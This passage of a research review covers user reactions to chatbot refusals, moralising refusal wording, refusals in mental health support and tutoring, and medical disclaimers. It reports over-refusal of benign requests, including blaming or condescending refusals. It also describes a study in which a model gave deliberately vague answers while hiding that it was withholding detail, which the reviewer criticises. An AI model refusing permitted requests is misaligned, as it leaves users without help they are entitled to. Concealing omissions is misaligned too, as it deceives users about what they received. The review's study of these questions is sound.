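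For example, the coefficients for frustration are 2.58 for a direct refusal, 0.69 for a mismatch, −0.34 for a malicious motive and 0.54 for the combination of a direct refusal and a malicious motive. Compared with a full answer to a benign question, a direct refusal of a benign question raises frustration by

2.58 + 0.69 = 3.27

A direct refusal of a malicious question raises it by

2.58 − 0.34 + 0.54 = 2.78

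Combining such totals with the averages in the first regression gives these approximate frustration ratings:

| Reply | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Partial compliance | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 5.4 | 4.9 |

A malicious motive made full answers slightly more frustrating and most refusals slightly less so. These changes nearly cancelled out when averaged across all the replies, so motive had almost no effect overall even though its effect depended on the type of reply.

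Zheng and colleagues interpret the interaction differently, writing that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than those with benign motives. The individual interaction coefficients seem to support this, but in the totals, participants with malicious motives reacted less negatively to every refusal except partial compliance, where motive made almost no difference. The same pattern is clearer in ratings of ethical appropriateness. People apparently found it more acceptable to refuse someone who meant harm, rating direct refusals about 3.1 when the motive was benign and 4.1 when it was malicious.

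The type of reply still affected frustration much more than the user's motive did. Changing the motive altered frustration by half a point at most. A direct refusal was about two points more frustrating than partial compliance when the motive was benign, and 1.5 points more when it was malicious. This supports Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the form of a refusal matters a great deal, particularly when a chatbot can't tell what the user intends.

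But the motives were assigned, and nobody could check whether participants kept to their roles. Someone told to imagine running a Ponzi scheme might rate a refusal as an annoyed fraudster would, or as an ordinary person who is glad the chatbot didn't help. If some participants did one and some did the other, the effect of motive would look smaller than it is. For refused questions, the two motives were also given to different groups, so the ratings can't show how the same person would react under each motive.

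### Is partial compliance honest?

People might mind partial compliance less because they don't realise that the chatbot is withholding anything. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write a reply that seemed cooperative but was deliberately vague, ambiguous or incomplete, and not to mention any refusal or limitation. They describe the effect as "an illusion of compliance". Their example reply begins "These processes typically involve several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions" and continues just as vaguely.

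A vague answer in place of a refusal could mislead users. One question in the experiment asked for interesting experiments with household chemicals, and the benign motive for asking was to plan lessons as a science teacher. A direct refusal would tell the teacher to look in a textbook, but after a vague paragraph they might conclude that the chatbot has no more specific information or that there are no good experiments to find. They could also spend several more messages asking for details that the chatbot won't give.

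Zheng and colleagues defend partial compliance by citing research in linguistics and social psychology. People often give vague replies out of politeness or kindness when an outright "no" would strain a relationship. The researchers also argue that giving general information respects the user's autonomy while withholding dangerous details. And because people responded about equally well whatever their assigned motive, a chatbot could use partial compliance without having to guess why a user is asking.

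The defence of vague answers justifies giving general information better than it justifies hiding that something is missing. When a friend answers an invitation with "I'll see how the week goes", most people recognise a polite refusal. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question has less reason to read a vague reply as a refusal. The safety benefit also comes from leaving out the details, and a chatbot can do that while telling the user that it is leaving them out.

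The transparency ratings don't resolve the objection. Partial compliance scored 4.41 on transparency and explained refusals scored 4.25, even though only the explained refusals told participants that the chatbot was declining and why. Participants did notice that partial compliance gave them less than a full answer, rating it 1.34 points lower on how far the chatbot had complied. But the gap for a direct refusal was 4.18 points, and someone who notices that a reply is incomplete may not know that this was deliberate.

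For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. Some of the users distinguished hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft ones that steer the conversation to another topic. One woman said that soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but that regular users came to see them as "camouflaged" and found it harder to work out what was going on. She preferred hard refusals because she could at least tell that something she had said had triggered the system.

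This is one person's view, and she was describing changes of topic rather than vague answers. Still, it suggests that users who learn a chatbot is sometimes vague on purpose may start to wonder about its other vague answers too. Zheng and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this drawback because each participant saw only one partially compliant reply.

A more honest version would give the same general information and tell the user that the chatbot is leaving out the details. GPT-5's reply about fireworks did this, and reviewers preferred GPT-5's replies to o3's, which suggests that partial compliance can also do better than older refusals when the chatbot is open about it. But Zheng and colleagues didn't test replies that disclose the omission, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage in their experiment would remain if the replies did. Comparing replies that differ only in that disclosure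 would show this directly.

The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal, so chatbots trained on the models' scores could learn to avoid it.

### Blame and moral language

When a chatbot explains a refusal, the reason it gives can blame the user. Li and colleagues analyse such wording using the linguistic concept of face, the self-image that people want others to respect. Refusing a request threatens the requester's face. An apology softens that threat but does some damage to the speaker's own image, while criticising the request makes the threat worse.

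By this standard, the chatbot refusals in the study did little to protect users. About 90% declined explicitly, and none used a hedge to soften the refusal. Only 3% gave an explanation before refusing. Many presented the request as harmful or unethical, or recommended a different action as morally better. Refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm were the most caring, but around 40% of them still expressed disapproval of what the user had asked for or intended.

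Expressions of concern could also imply a judgement about the user. When a prompt asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were thinking about harming others. Li and colleagues counted this as empathy but pointed out that it also treats the user as possibly ill. Someone researching a crime novel might find it more insulting than a plain refusal.

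Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots refusing unsafe requests typically apologised and then moralised, telling users what was "important" and "not appropriate". Like Li and colleagues, she analysed only the text of the refusals, so neither study shows how many users resent the moralising.

Tang and colleagues' interviews provide some evidence that moral disapproval can hurt. The woman who disliked camouflaged refusals said she felt ashamed when a chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate, and that many users felt blamed. Another participant told a chatbot that alcohol now made him more tired than when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt he was being treated like a child, because he already knew he could see a doctor.

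The users preferred refusals that attributed the limit to the system. One praised the companion chatbot Replika for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic, which she found more positive than a hard refusal. But this wording can mislead users, as disguised partial compliance does. If a developer's rule forbids the topic, the chatbot isn't still learning about it, and the user may come back later expecting an answer. In that case, "The rules I work under don't allow this" would be true and would also avoid blaming the user.

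Before the interviews, 32 users and 21 mental health professionals completed a survey in which they rated the psychological impact of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average rating of 3.64, slightly on the harmful side, but their ratings varied widely (standard deviation 1.92), so they evidently didn't all see refusals as harmful. Users read different examples depending on what they used chatbots for, so some of the variation may reflect differences between the examples rather than between users. The researchers also took the examples from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to post about bad experiences than good ones.

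Experiments with robots test blame more directly. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether the absent student's wallet had money in it. The robot replied with a mild question, such as whether the student was sure they should be asking, or with a rebuke that called the request wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

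Jackson and colleagues expected people to prefer a response whose harshness matched the seriousness of the request. They report that poorly matched responses made the robot seem inappropriately polite, direct or harsh, and made it less likeable. However, the likeability data slightly favour a simpler model, in which the tone and the request each had a separate effect and matching played no special role. This model predicted the data 10.3 times better than a model with no effects (a Bayes factor of 10.3), compared with 6.9 times better for a model in which the effect of tone also depended on the request.

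Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, put participants in the position of the person making the request. Thirty-one people from a university community played a team member who asked a robot to do something wrong while a teammate was out of the room. The requests ranged from handing over the teammate's payment code to helping with a harmless prank. Each participant heard four styles of response to every request:

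| Style | Robot's response |
|---|---|
| Blunt | Called the request "absolutely wrong" and "unacceptable" |
| Familiar | Addressed the person as "friend" and asked a sarcastic question |
| Formal | Apologised and said that the team doesn't ask such things |
| Vague | Expressed surprise at the request without clearly refusing |

Participants in the robot experiment judged the direct styles, blunt and formal, to be more effective and more appropriate than the familiar and vague ones. So open disapproval isn't always unwelcome, and softening it with friendliness or vagueness can make a refusal seem less effective and less appropriate. But most of the requests would have harmed a third person, and the participants were only acting. People who tell a chatbot about their own distress are in a very different position. Tang and colleagues' participants described feeling shame, which is a reason not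 to apply the robot results to such people.

None of these studies compares chatbot refusals that differ only in whether they blame the user. The explained refusals in Zheng and colleagues' study could cite possible harm, but the study didn't compare different kinds of reason. A direct test would give users the same refusal with three different reasons: that the request is wrong, that the developer's rules forbid it, or that the system can't do it. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), a study of chatbots that give people feedback on their behaviour, found a trade-off between engaging users and avoiding reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is pressuring them. Users might therefore read an inoffensive refusal less closely, so the test should measure how closely they read it as well as how much it annoys them.

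### Apologies and length

Apologies have almost disappeared from the refusals of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the experiments described here don't show whether users miss them. Mott and colleagues' formal response combined an apology with a statement of duty and a reference to the team's rules, so the apology may not explain its good ratings.

Most of the relevant research concerns apologies for mistakes. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, finds that apologising can make a system more likeable and more human-like. In one study it covers, a robot moved unexpectedly and hit its user. Users recovered more quickly if the robot apologised, and showed less stress when it later moved suddenly again. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares routine, explanatory and empathic apologies from chatbots, but it also covers errors (hallucinations, factual mistakes and bias) rather than refusals.

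These results may not carry over to refusals. Apologising for a mistake implies that the system should have done otherwise and will try to do better. In a policy refusal, the chatbot is doing what its developer intended and will do the same next time. Users may therefore read "I'm sorry" as ordinary courtesy or as insincere, especially if a moral judgement follows. An apology may suit a knowledge refusal better, since the system has failed to meet a reasonable request.

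The effect of length is also unclear, because in most of these experiments the longer refusals included content that the shorter ones lacked. Wester and colleagues' baseline was brief and gave no reason. Zheng and colleagues' explained refusals added a reason, and their redirections added an alternative. People may have valued that content, or they may have taken a longer reply as a sign of effort. Testing a direct refusal with an added sentence of polite filler would help to separate these explanations. If the filler raised ratings as much as a reason did, there would be little evidence that the reason itself mattered. If it didn't, a short refusal with one specific reason might work as well as a long one.

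## Does the reaction depend on the task and the reason for refusing?

A chatbot may refuse for a technical reason, such as being unable to look up today's gold price, or for a policy reason, such as its developer forbidding it to explain how to hack a computer. Wester and colleagues studied these two kinds of refusal in separate experiments, so their results don't show which kind people mind more. In votes on real conversations, policy refusals did much worse than technical ones.

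### Votes on real requests

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type any prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. The analysis included only conversations with a single prompt, which left 49,938 pairs of replies.

To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand. He sorted them into ordinary answers, policy refusals (which he calls "ethical"), knowledge refusals ("technical"), and answers with an ethical or technical disclaimer. A reply that gave both kinds of reason for declining counted as a policy refusal, and one that declined and then offered something else still counted as a refusal. He then trained a language model on these labels and used it to classify all the replies. It agreed with his labels on 88% of the test replies. Random classification errors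 would tend to make the differences between categories look smaller than they are.

| Reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Knowledge refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
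| Policy refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

If ties are left out, ordinary answers won about 52% of their votes, knowledge refusals 26% and policy refusals 14%. After Pasch controlled for which models were competing, how long the replies were and how closely they matched the prompt, a policy refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a knowledge refusal by 21.

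Answers with an ethical disclaimer did far better than policy refusals, even when voters compared them with ordinary answers. Voters apparently minded a model voicing an ethical concern much less than getting no answer.

Pasch had considered two opposite predictions about how the reason for refusing would affect users. People might respect a policy refusal as responsible and see a knowledge refusal as incompetent, or they might feel judged by a policy refusal and accept a knowledge refusal as a fact about the software. He interprets the votes as supporting the second prediction.

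However, the two kinds of refusal also respond to different prompts, so policy refusals could lose more often even if nobody felt judged. If one model can't look up the gold price, the price another model gives may be made up, and a voter who notices has good reason to prefer the refusal. But a model that writes an edgy joke after another refuses may have given the voter exactly what they wanted. Voters also didn't always know the reason for a refusal. Pasch's example of a policy refusal is a bare apology in reply to a question about hacking, with no mention of ethics or rules.

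### Sensitive requests and tailored refusals

Policy refusals did somewhat better when the request was clearly sensitive. Pasch ran the 2,655 refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text about subjects such as violence, hate and illegal activity. It flagged 796 of them. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of votes and lost 43%, while refusals of the other prompts won 7% and lost 55%. The unflagged prompts included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when they can see a good reason for it.

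This is plausible, but these percentages don't take account of what the rival model did. A flagged prompt is more likely to make both models refuse, and a refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against an answer. Suppose a policy refusal wins 4% of votes against answers and 15% against other refusals. If 30% of rivals also refuse, its overall win rate is

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 15% = 7.3%

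If 60% of rivals refuse, the rate rises to 10.6%. All of these figures except the 4% are invented, but they show that the whole difference could arise even if voters were no more tolerant of refusals.

The breakdown by subject is even less reliable. Refusals of prompts flagged for hate won 17% of votes, but only 41 prompts were in that category. The published rates for sexual prompts match those for violent prompts in every column, and the rates for illicit prompts match those for violently illicit ones. This may be a copying error.

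Refusals also did better when they engaged with the request. Pasch used software to score how close each refusal was in meaning to the prompt. A score one standard deviation higher went with a win rate 1.6 points higher for policy refusals and 2.5 points higher for knowledge refusals. Policy refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, a large difference given their overall win rate of 8%. Length made no significant difference for knowledge refusals. Perhaps a short statement that the system has no live data is all users need, while a short policy refusal leaves them wondering what they did wrong.

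These results fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that people react worst to a bare refusal. But the longer refusals were not randomly assigned, and a character count doesn't show whether the extra text gave a reason, an alternative or part of the answer.

### What a vote can show

Arena voters chose their own prompts, so they probably cared more about the replies than people who rate a stranger's conversation do. But they often saw the refusal beside a reply that had done what they asked, which may have made the refusal look worse. Some may also have come to test which model would break its rules, and they would prefer the one that did.

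A vote also doesn't show how strongly the user felt, whether the feeling lasted, or whether the user came back. Pasch analysed votes rather than voters, so he can't say whether the few votes for refusals came from people who generally like caution. Some may have come from people who got a poor answer from the other model.

### Refusals in emotional support

Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort may experience a refusal as rejection and may have nobody else to turn to, whereas an Arena voter can read the other reply.

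In the survey by Tang and colleagues, the mental health professionals rated the psychological impact of refusals at 4.07 on average, compared with the users' 3.64. The scale's midpoint is 4, so the professionals saw refusals as about neutral rather than helpful. The gap between the groups could easily be due to chance, because few people took part and their ratings varied widely. The groups also read different examples, because the researchers gave the professionals theirs at random.

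Both groups together rated the short-term impact at 3.49 and the long-term impact, over days or longer, at 4.07. They apparently expected the initial hurt to fade. But these were predictions about written examples, and the researchers didn't follow anyone over time. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal when seeking support.

Tang and colleagues used their interviews to divide the experience into five stages: expectations, the trigger, the wording, the referral to other help and the aftermath.

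A user's expectations can make a refusal hurt more. One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles and hearing other people's stories, and he was angry when it limited what they could discuss. Another user thought of it as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him during an online conflict. The professionals pointed out that therapists explain the limits of their role in advance, including their duty to act if they believe someone may be about to die by suicide. Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation became personal.

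The reaction also depends on what triggers the refusal, because users felt insulted when the system misread them. A woman who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when it told her that it couldn't break curses. Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing, and the professionals made a similar suggestion. One of them, discussing a refused request about where to find methamphetamine, said a clinician would ask what the person hoped to get from it. Another described how clinicians assess suicide risk in steps, asking about plans, means and past attempts, and respond more strongly as the risk rises.

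When the chatbot refused, users noticed its voice change from warm to impersonal. A man who regarded ChatGPT as a friend said it felt like losing a friend. A professional worried that someone who already felt hopeless would conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

Reactions to the referral depended on whether users could get other help. The same man lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, and later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. A disabled woman feared that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her door, and was upset by suggestions such as taking a walk outside. One professional proposed asking people which of two helplines they would rather use, so that they still had a choice.

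Afterwards, some users came to accept the refusal as a safety measure, though one of them still felt that nobody could help him. Another switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini. A professional said that when she has to break a client's trust to keep them safe, she can often repair the relationship later, which a chatbot may not be able to do.

These accounts suggest that users' reactions may depend on their attachment to the chatbot and their access to other help. The researchers interviewed only six users, all volunteers, so the accounts can't show how strong either effect is.

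### Does an abrupt refusal cause harm?

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a sudden refusal can itself cause psychological harm. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" because it comes from the way a safety measure ends an emotional conversation, not from the user's original problem.

The argument relies on a comparison with therapy. People who confide in a chatbot may come to trust it and feel attached. A therapist who ended treatment without warning would be abandoning the client, and professional ethics forbids this because it can cause distress and mistrust. A chatbot's safety rules tend to take effect when the user is most distressed, so a sudden refusal may feel like abandonment and discourage the person from seeking help elsewhere.

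The comparison has limits, some of which Ni and Yang acknowledge. A chatbot has no professional duty to the user and hasn't agreed on treatment goals with them. The evidence that users feel rejected consists largely of individual accounts, including an anonymous social media post by someone whose supportive conversation ended in a safety warning. Ni and Yang present their paper as a conceptual framework and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

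Ni and Yang propose replacing the sudden stop with a gradual one. The chatbot would explain its limits early on. When a rule applied, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the rule in plain words, say that the limit comes from its design and offer two to four safe options. Ni and Yang haven't tested this approach, but it matches much of what Tang and colleagues' participants asked for.

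The argument is hard to test mainly because distressed people are more likely to trigger safety rules. If they feel worse afterwards, the refusal may not be the cause. Ni and Yang call for long-term studies and randomised trials that separate the effect of how a chatbot refuses from users' existing vulnerability. In such a trial, researchers could measure distress beforehand, apply the same safety limit to everyone and randomly assign either an abrupt or a gradual refusal. They would then measure distress and help-seeking over the following hours and weeks. They would also need to check whether gradual refusals prolong dangerous conversations, a risk that Ni and Yang raise.

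Research on larger changes to companion chatbots offers indirect evidence. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 such changes. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes began. Expressions of several kinds of distress rose more when a change removed or heavily restricted something that had sustained users' relationships with the chatbot.

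But many of these changes were far more drastic than a single refusal, and some shut down the service. For changes that left users with some access, Do and colleagues required a record of users reacting badly, so the sample leaves out those that people took calmly. The results show that losing a companion chatbot can coincide with distress in a community, but not that one refused message has the same effect.

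Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues that is closer to what Ni and Yang propose. Warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were more attached to the AI. This supports advance warning, but the experiment didn't test the other steps Ni and Yang propose.

### When users may want the chatbot to hold back

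In education, a chatbot can withhold an answer to help students learn to find it themselves, which they may want even if they also want the solution now. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 students on a university programming course a chatbot tutor that explained concepts but refused to write code. After starting a chat, students could remove this restriction by pressing a "See Solution" button, and the instructors told students they were free to use it.

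Half of the students never pressed the button, 18% used it for one of the three tasks, 18% for two and 14% for all three. Those who avoided it mostly said they wanted to learn by solving the problem themselves. Others found the restricted tutor helpful enough, or felt that seeing the solution would be cheating even though it was allowed. Those who used it were often stuck or short of time, and some were just curious. A few blamed their own lack of self-control, including one who wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy."

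Students responded very differently to the same restriction, and the same student often responded differently from one task to the next. For example, 39% used the button when writing a function to identify prime numbers, but only 17% did when fixing a function that looked for repeated values. Students who used it on all three tasks averaged 66 in their supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. The students who always used it may have needed more help to begin with, so this doesn't show that seeing solutions harmed their learning.

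Button presses don't directly measure annoyance either, because some students used the button to check work they had already finished. The restricted tutor also had no description of the task unless the student gave it one, so some students may have pressed the button because the tutor's help was poor rather than because it refused to write code.

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, measured frustration directly. They had 131 adults complete three Python programming tasks, each with a different chatbot tutor. One tutor answered questions or wrote code on request. Another responded with questions and gave the answer only as a last resort. The third, an adaptive tutor, also began with a question, but if the learner remained stuck, it gave a hint and then a worked example of a similar problem. After three failed attempts to help with a decision, it made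 that decision for the learner and moved on.

On a scale from 1 to 5, average frustration was 2.02 with the tutor that answered on request, 2.44 with the adaptive tutor and 2.73 with the one that only asked questions. The adaptive tutor's average differed significantly from each of the other two. This suggests that people are less frustrated by a delay when help eventually arrives. However, the question-only tutor may not have said it was refusing, and participants rated their frustration with the whole task rather than with a particular reply.

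Participants also reported understanding their solution better after using the adaptive tutor (average rating 3.66) than after using the question-only tutor (3.40). The tutor that answered on request averaged 3.47, which wasn't significantly different from the adaptive tutor's rating. Lower frustration therefore wasn't clearly linked to better reported understanding.

Outside tutoring, programmers also get knowledge refusals when they ask for something the system can't do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found at least one such refusal in 138 of 450 conversations that the researchers had labelled for apparent misconceptions about the assistant's abilities. These refusals were most common when users wanted output other than text. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary programming conversations. Neither these counts nor Dai and colleagues'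 counts of refusals on political and social topics show how users reacted.

Creative writers sometimes welcome a refusal, depending on what they asked for. In *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and Zhu, 2026), 22 writers brought requests from their own work, such as turning ideas into an outline or continuing a story. GPT-4o first answered the requests normally and then, on the researchers' instructions, refused them in several styles. In the refusals, it wrote that an AI lacked the necessary human experience and that asking one for this kind of help was inappropriate. It also suggested three activities to try instead.

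Writers were more willing to accept refusals of creative requests than of technical ones such as checking grammar or looking up facts. They often wanted original ideas to come from their own experience, but saw no similar value in doing a search themselves. Timing also mattered, but in different ways for different writers. One said a refusal at the beginning, when ideas were still unclear, might make them give up. Another disliked being refused once they knew what they wanted to write. A third would have liked refusals for any creative task because they valued the mental exercise.

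Writers also reacted differently to the reason the chatbot gave for refusing. Those who wanted it to be a tool preferred factual explanations of what it couldn't do, and some felt scolded when it called their request inappropriate. Some who wanted a friendly collaborator found the same criticism caring. A few liked harsh personal criticism because it made them want to prove the chatbot wrong.

These writers may have been unusually tolerant. Qin and colleagues had told them to expect refusals, and they had already seen an ordinary answer to each request, so they lost little when the chatbot refused. The researchers also defined acceptance as being willing to think about when to use AI, which someone can do while still finding the refusal annoying. A field study could test whether writers are this tolerant in their own work by letting them set rules for when a chatbot should refuse and recording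 how often they override those rules under a deadline.

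## What do medical and legal disclaimers do to trust and behaviour?

Unlike a refusal, a disclaimer leaves the user with an answer, but it is meant to keep them from relying on that answer as they would on a doctor's or lawyer's advice. In experiments so far, general warnings have hardly changed how much people trust what they read. Few studies have measured what people do next, such as whether they check with a professional.

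### How common are medical disclaimers?

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 common medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the model released in 2022 to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

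These figures cover only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. They would have recorded an answer ending "ask your pharmacist before taking both" as having no disclaimer.

The 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its disclaimer rate varied widely by subject. It added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Someone asking whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets would rarely have seen a disclaimer even then, so there were few to lose on questions like that.

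The share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer reportedly fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin images. Even if the other three 2025 models had never added one, the average across all four would be about 10%.

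More recently, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, wrote 19 short mental health cases, each in three versions, as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking. Of the 35,055 answers they collected from 41 models, 11% included a disclaimer and 85% advised consulting a professional.

The 11% is an average, and the rate varied widely between models. Twenty-one models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, added a disclaimer to fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus added one to 91%. Disclaimers were more common when a patient or relative seemed to be asking (14%) than when a clinician did (6%), and most common in answers about medication (21%). Flathers and colleagues tested different models and asked only about mental health, where disclaimers had been unusually frequent before, so the 11% doesn't show that disclaimers have become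 more common again since 2025.

Advice to see a professional, by contrast, is still routine. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, analysed 908 answers that four models gave in July 2025 to questions from real patients. Almost all of them recommended a medical professional, at least if the symptoms persisted or got worse. Whether medical caution has nearly vanished or is nearly universal therefore depends on what one counts:

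| Source | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Statement that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified | 0.97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Statement that the model is an AI, not a doctor or not qualified | 11% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Advice to consult a professional | 85% |
| Reis | Advice to consult a medical professional | 97% |

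The 85% figure may be somewhat high. A language model did the counting, and in a sample that human coders also checked, the model found such advice in 85% of answers while the coders found it in 74%.

Disclaimer rates also depend on how people ask, so no single percentage describes what users see. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of questions about children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o added disclaimers to 97% of its answers. Sharma's team had found rates as low as 1% to 2% for chest X-rays and skin images in OpenAI models from late 2024. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 83% of written answers about back pain but only 28% of answers that involved images.

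Users may also see warnings that these counts miss. The three teams in the table sent their questions through programming interfaces, which leave out notices shown in an app. In January 2026, for example, ChatGPT displayed a general notice that it can make mistakes and that users should consider checking important information.

### Do disclaimers make people trust an answer less?

An experiment in Germany tested a notice of this general kind. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone then read the same conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. About half, chosen at random, first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data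 sources were unknown and that the quality of its information might suffer.

Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness and objectivity and the credibility of its information. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trustworthiness or credibility. The estimated drops were about 0.14 and 0.12 standard deviations, below the 0.3 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. For trustworthiness, the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from zero to about 0.3. The disclaimer significantly lowered ratings of objectivity, but only by about 0.2 standard deviations.

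People's existing attitudes were much more closely related to their ratings. The researchers expressed each relationship as Cohen's *f*, which converts into the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the others are held fixed:

share = *f*² / (1 + *f*²)

The disclaimer accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings (*f* = 0.07), compared with about 23% for attitudes towards chatbots (*f* = 0.55). People who used chatbots often, or who were comfortable with nanoparticles in sunscreen, also gave higher ratings.

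However, the researchers asked about these attitudes after participants had read the conversation, so a good impression of ChatAI may have improved some people's opinion of chatbots in general. The attitudes also predict trust itself rather than a disclaimer's effect on it. The researchers tested for moderators of that effect and reported no significant ones, but 508 people may have been too few to reveal one because moderators are harder to detect than average effects.

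The experiment is limited in what it can show about safety because ChatAI's information was correct, so participants would have gained nothing by trusting it less. A useful disclaimer would reduce trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. Testing that requires both kinds of answer, each with and without the disclaimer. Participants also considered the topic fairly unimportant and were reading someone else's conversation. A person deciding whether to stop taking a prescribed drug might pay more attention to the same warning.

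*Always Check Important Information!* reports a result similar to the German one, from three experiments on scientific texts that people believed an AI had written or helped to write. The type of disclaimer generally made no difference to how readers perceived the text, and in the third experiment a basic disclaimer had no more effect than none.

### Do they make people seek a second opinion?

Someone can trust an answer and still check it, so a disclaimer might change behaviour without changing trust. In the survey in *But it sounded confident*, 115 participants each read 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not, and seven of the 15 carried a disclaimer. After each exchange, participants rated whether they would follow the advice and whether they would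 seek a second opinion.

Between 50% and 89% of participants would seek a second opinion after reading an answer with a disclaimer, depending on the answer. The lowest figure was for accurate advice about a rash. The highest was for an answer that told the user to ignore their heartburn because it is never dangerous, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the heartburn advice was accurate, so they had a good reason to want a second opinion whether or not they noticed the disclaimer.

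Participants were just as cautious about answers without a disclaimer. For each of these answers, at least 63% must have said they would seek a second opinion. The published range is 41% to 89%, but the 41% must be a mistake, because at most 21% of participants were neutral and at most 16% disagreed for any answer.

These numbers can't show what the disclaimers did, because the answers with and without them differed in other ways. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were accurate, compared with only four of the eight without one. Suppose that a disclaimer raises the share of people seeking a second opinion by *b* percentage points and inaccurate advice raises it by *c*. Even if nothing else differed, the gap between the two sets of answers would be

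*b* + *c*(1/7 − 4/8) ≈ *b* − 0.36*c*

If inaccurate advice added a hypothetical 25 points, it would hide a disclaimer effect of about 9 points. Comparing only inaccurate answers wouldn't solve the problem, because only one of them had a disclaimer, the glaringly bad advice about heartburn.

The survey also presented the exchanges in a fixed order, so participants may have become more suspicious or tired as they went along. The wording of the disclaimers varied too. Some said that the advice did not replace a professional opinion, while others told the user to consult a healthcare provider. The second wording is close to asking users to seek a second opinion, which the survey then measured. Denecke and Gabarron, who ran the survey, describe their findings as exploratory for these reasons.

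Accuracy was by far the strongest predictor of trust in the study. Age, gender, earlier use of chatbots for medical advice and self-rated health literacy were not significantly associated with trust. The statistical model of trust did not include disclaimers, so it doesn't compare their effect with that of accuracy. It does show that people's trust partly follows the quality of the advice. This protects them only partially, since between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the answer, thought an inaccurate answer was accurate.

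All of these results reflect what people said they would do about imaginary symptoms, and their actual behaviour may differ. Reis cites an experiment by Bickmore and colleagues in which people who heard a spoken disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

### What about legal advice?

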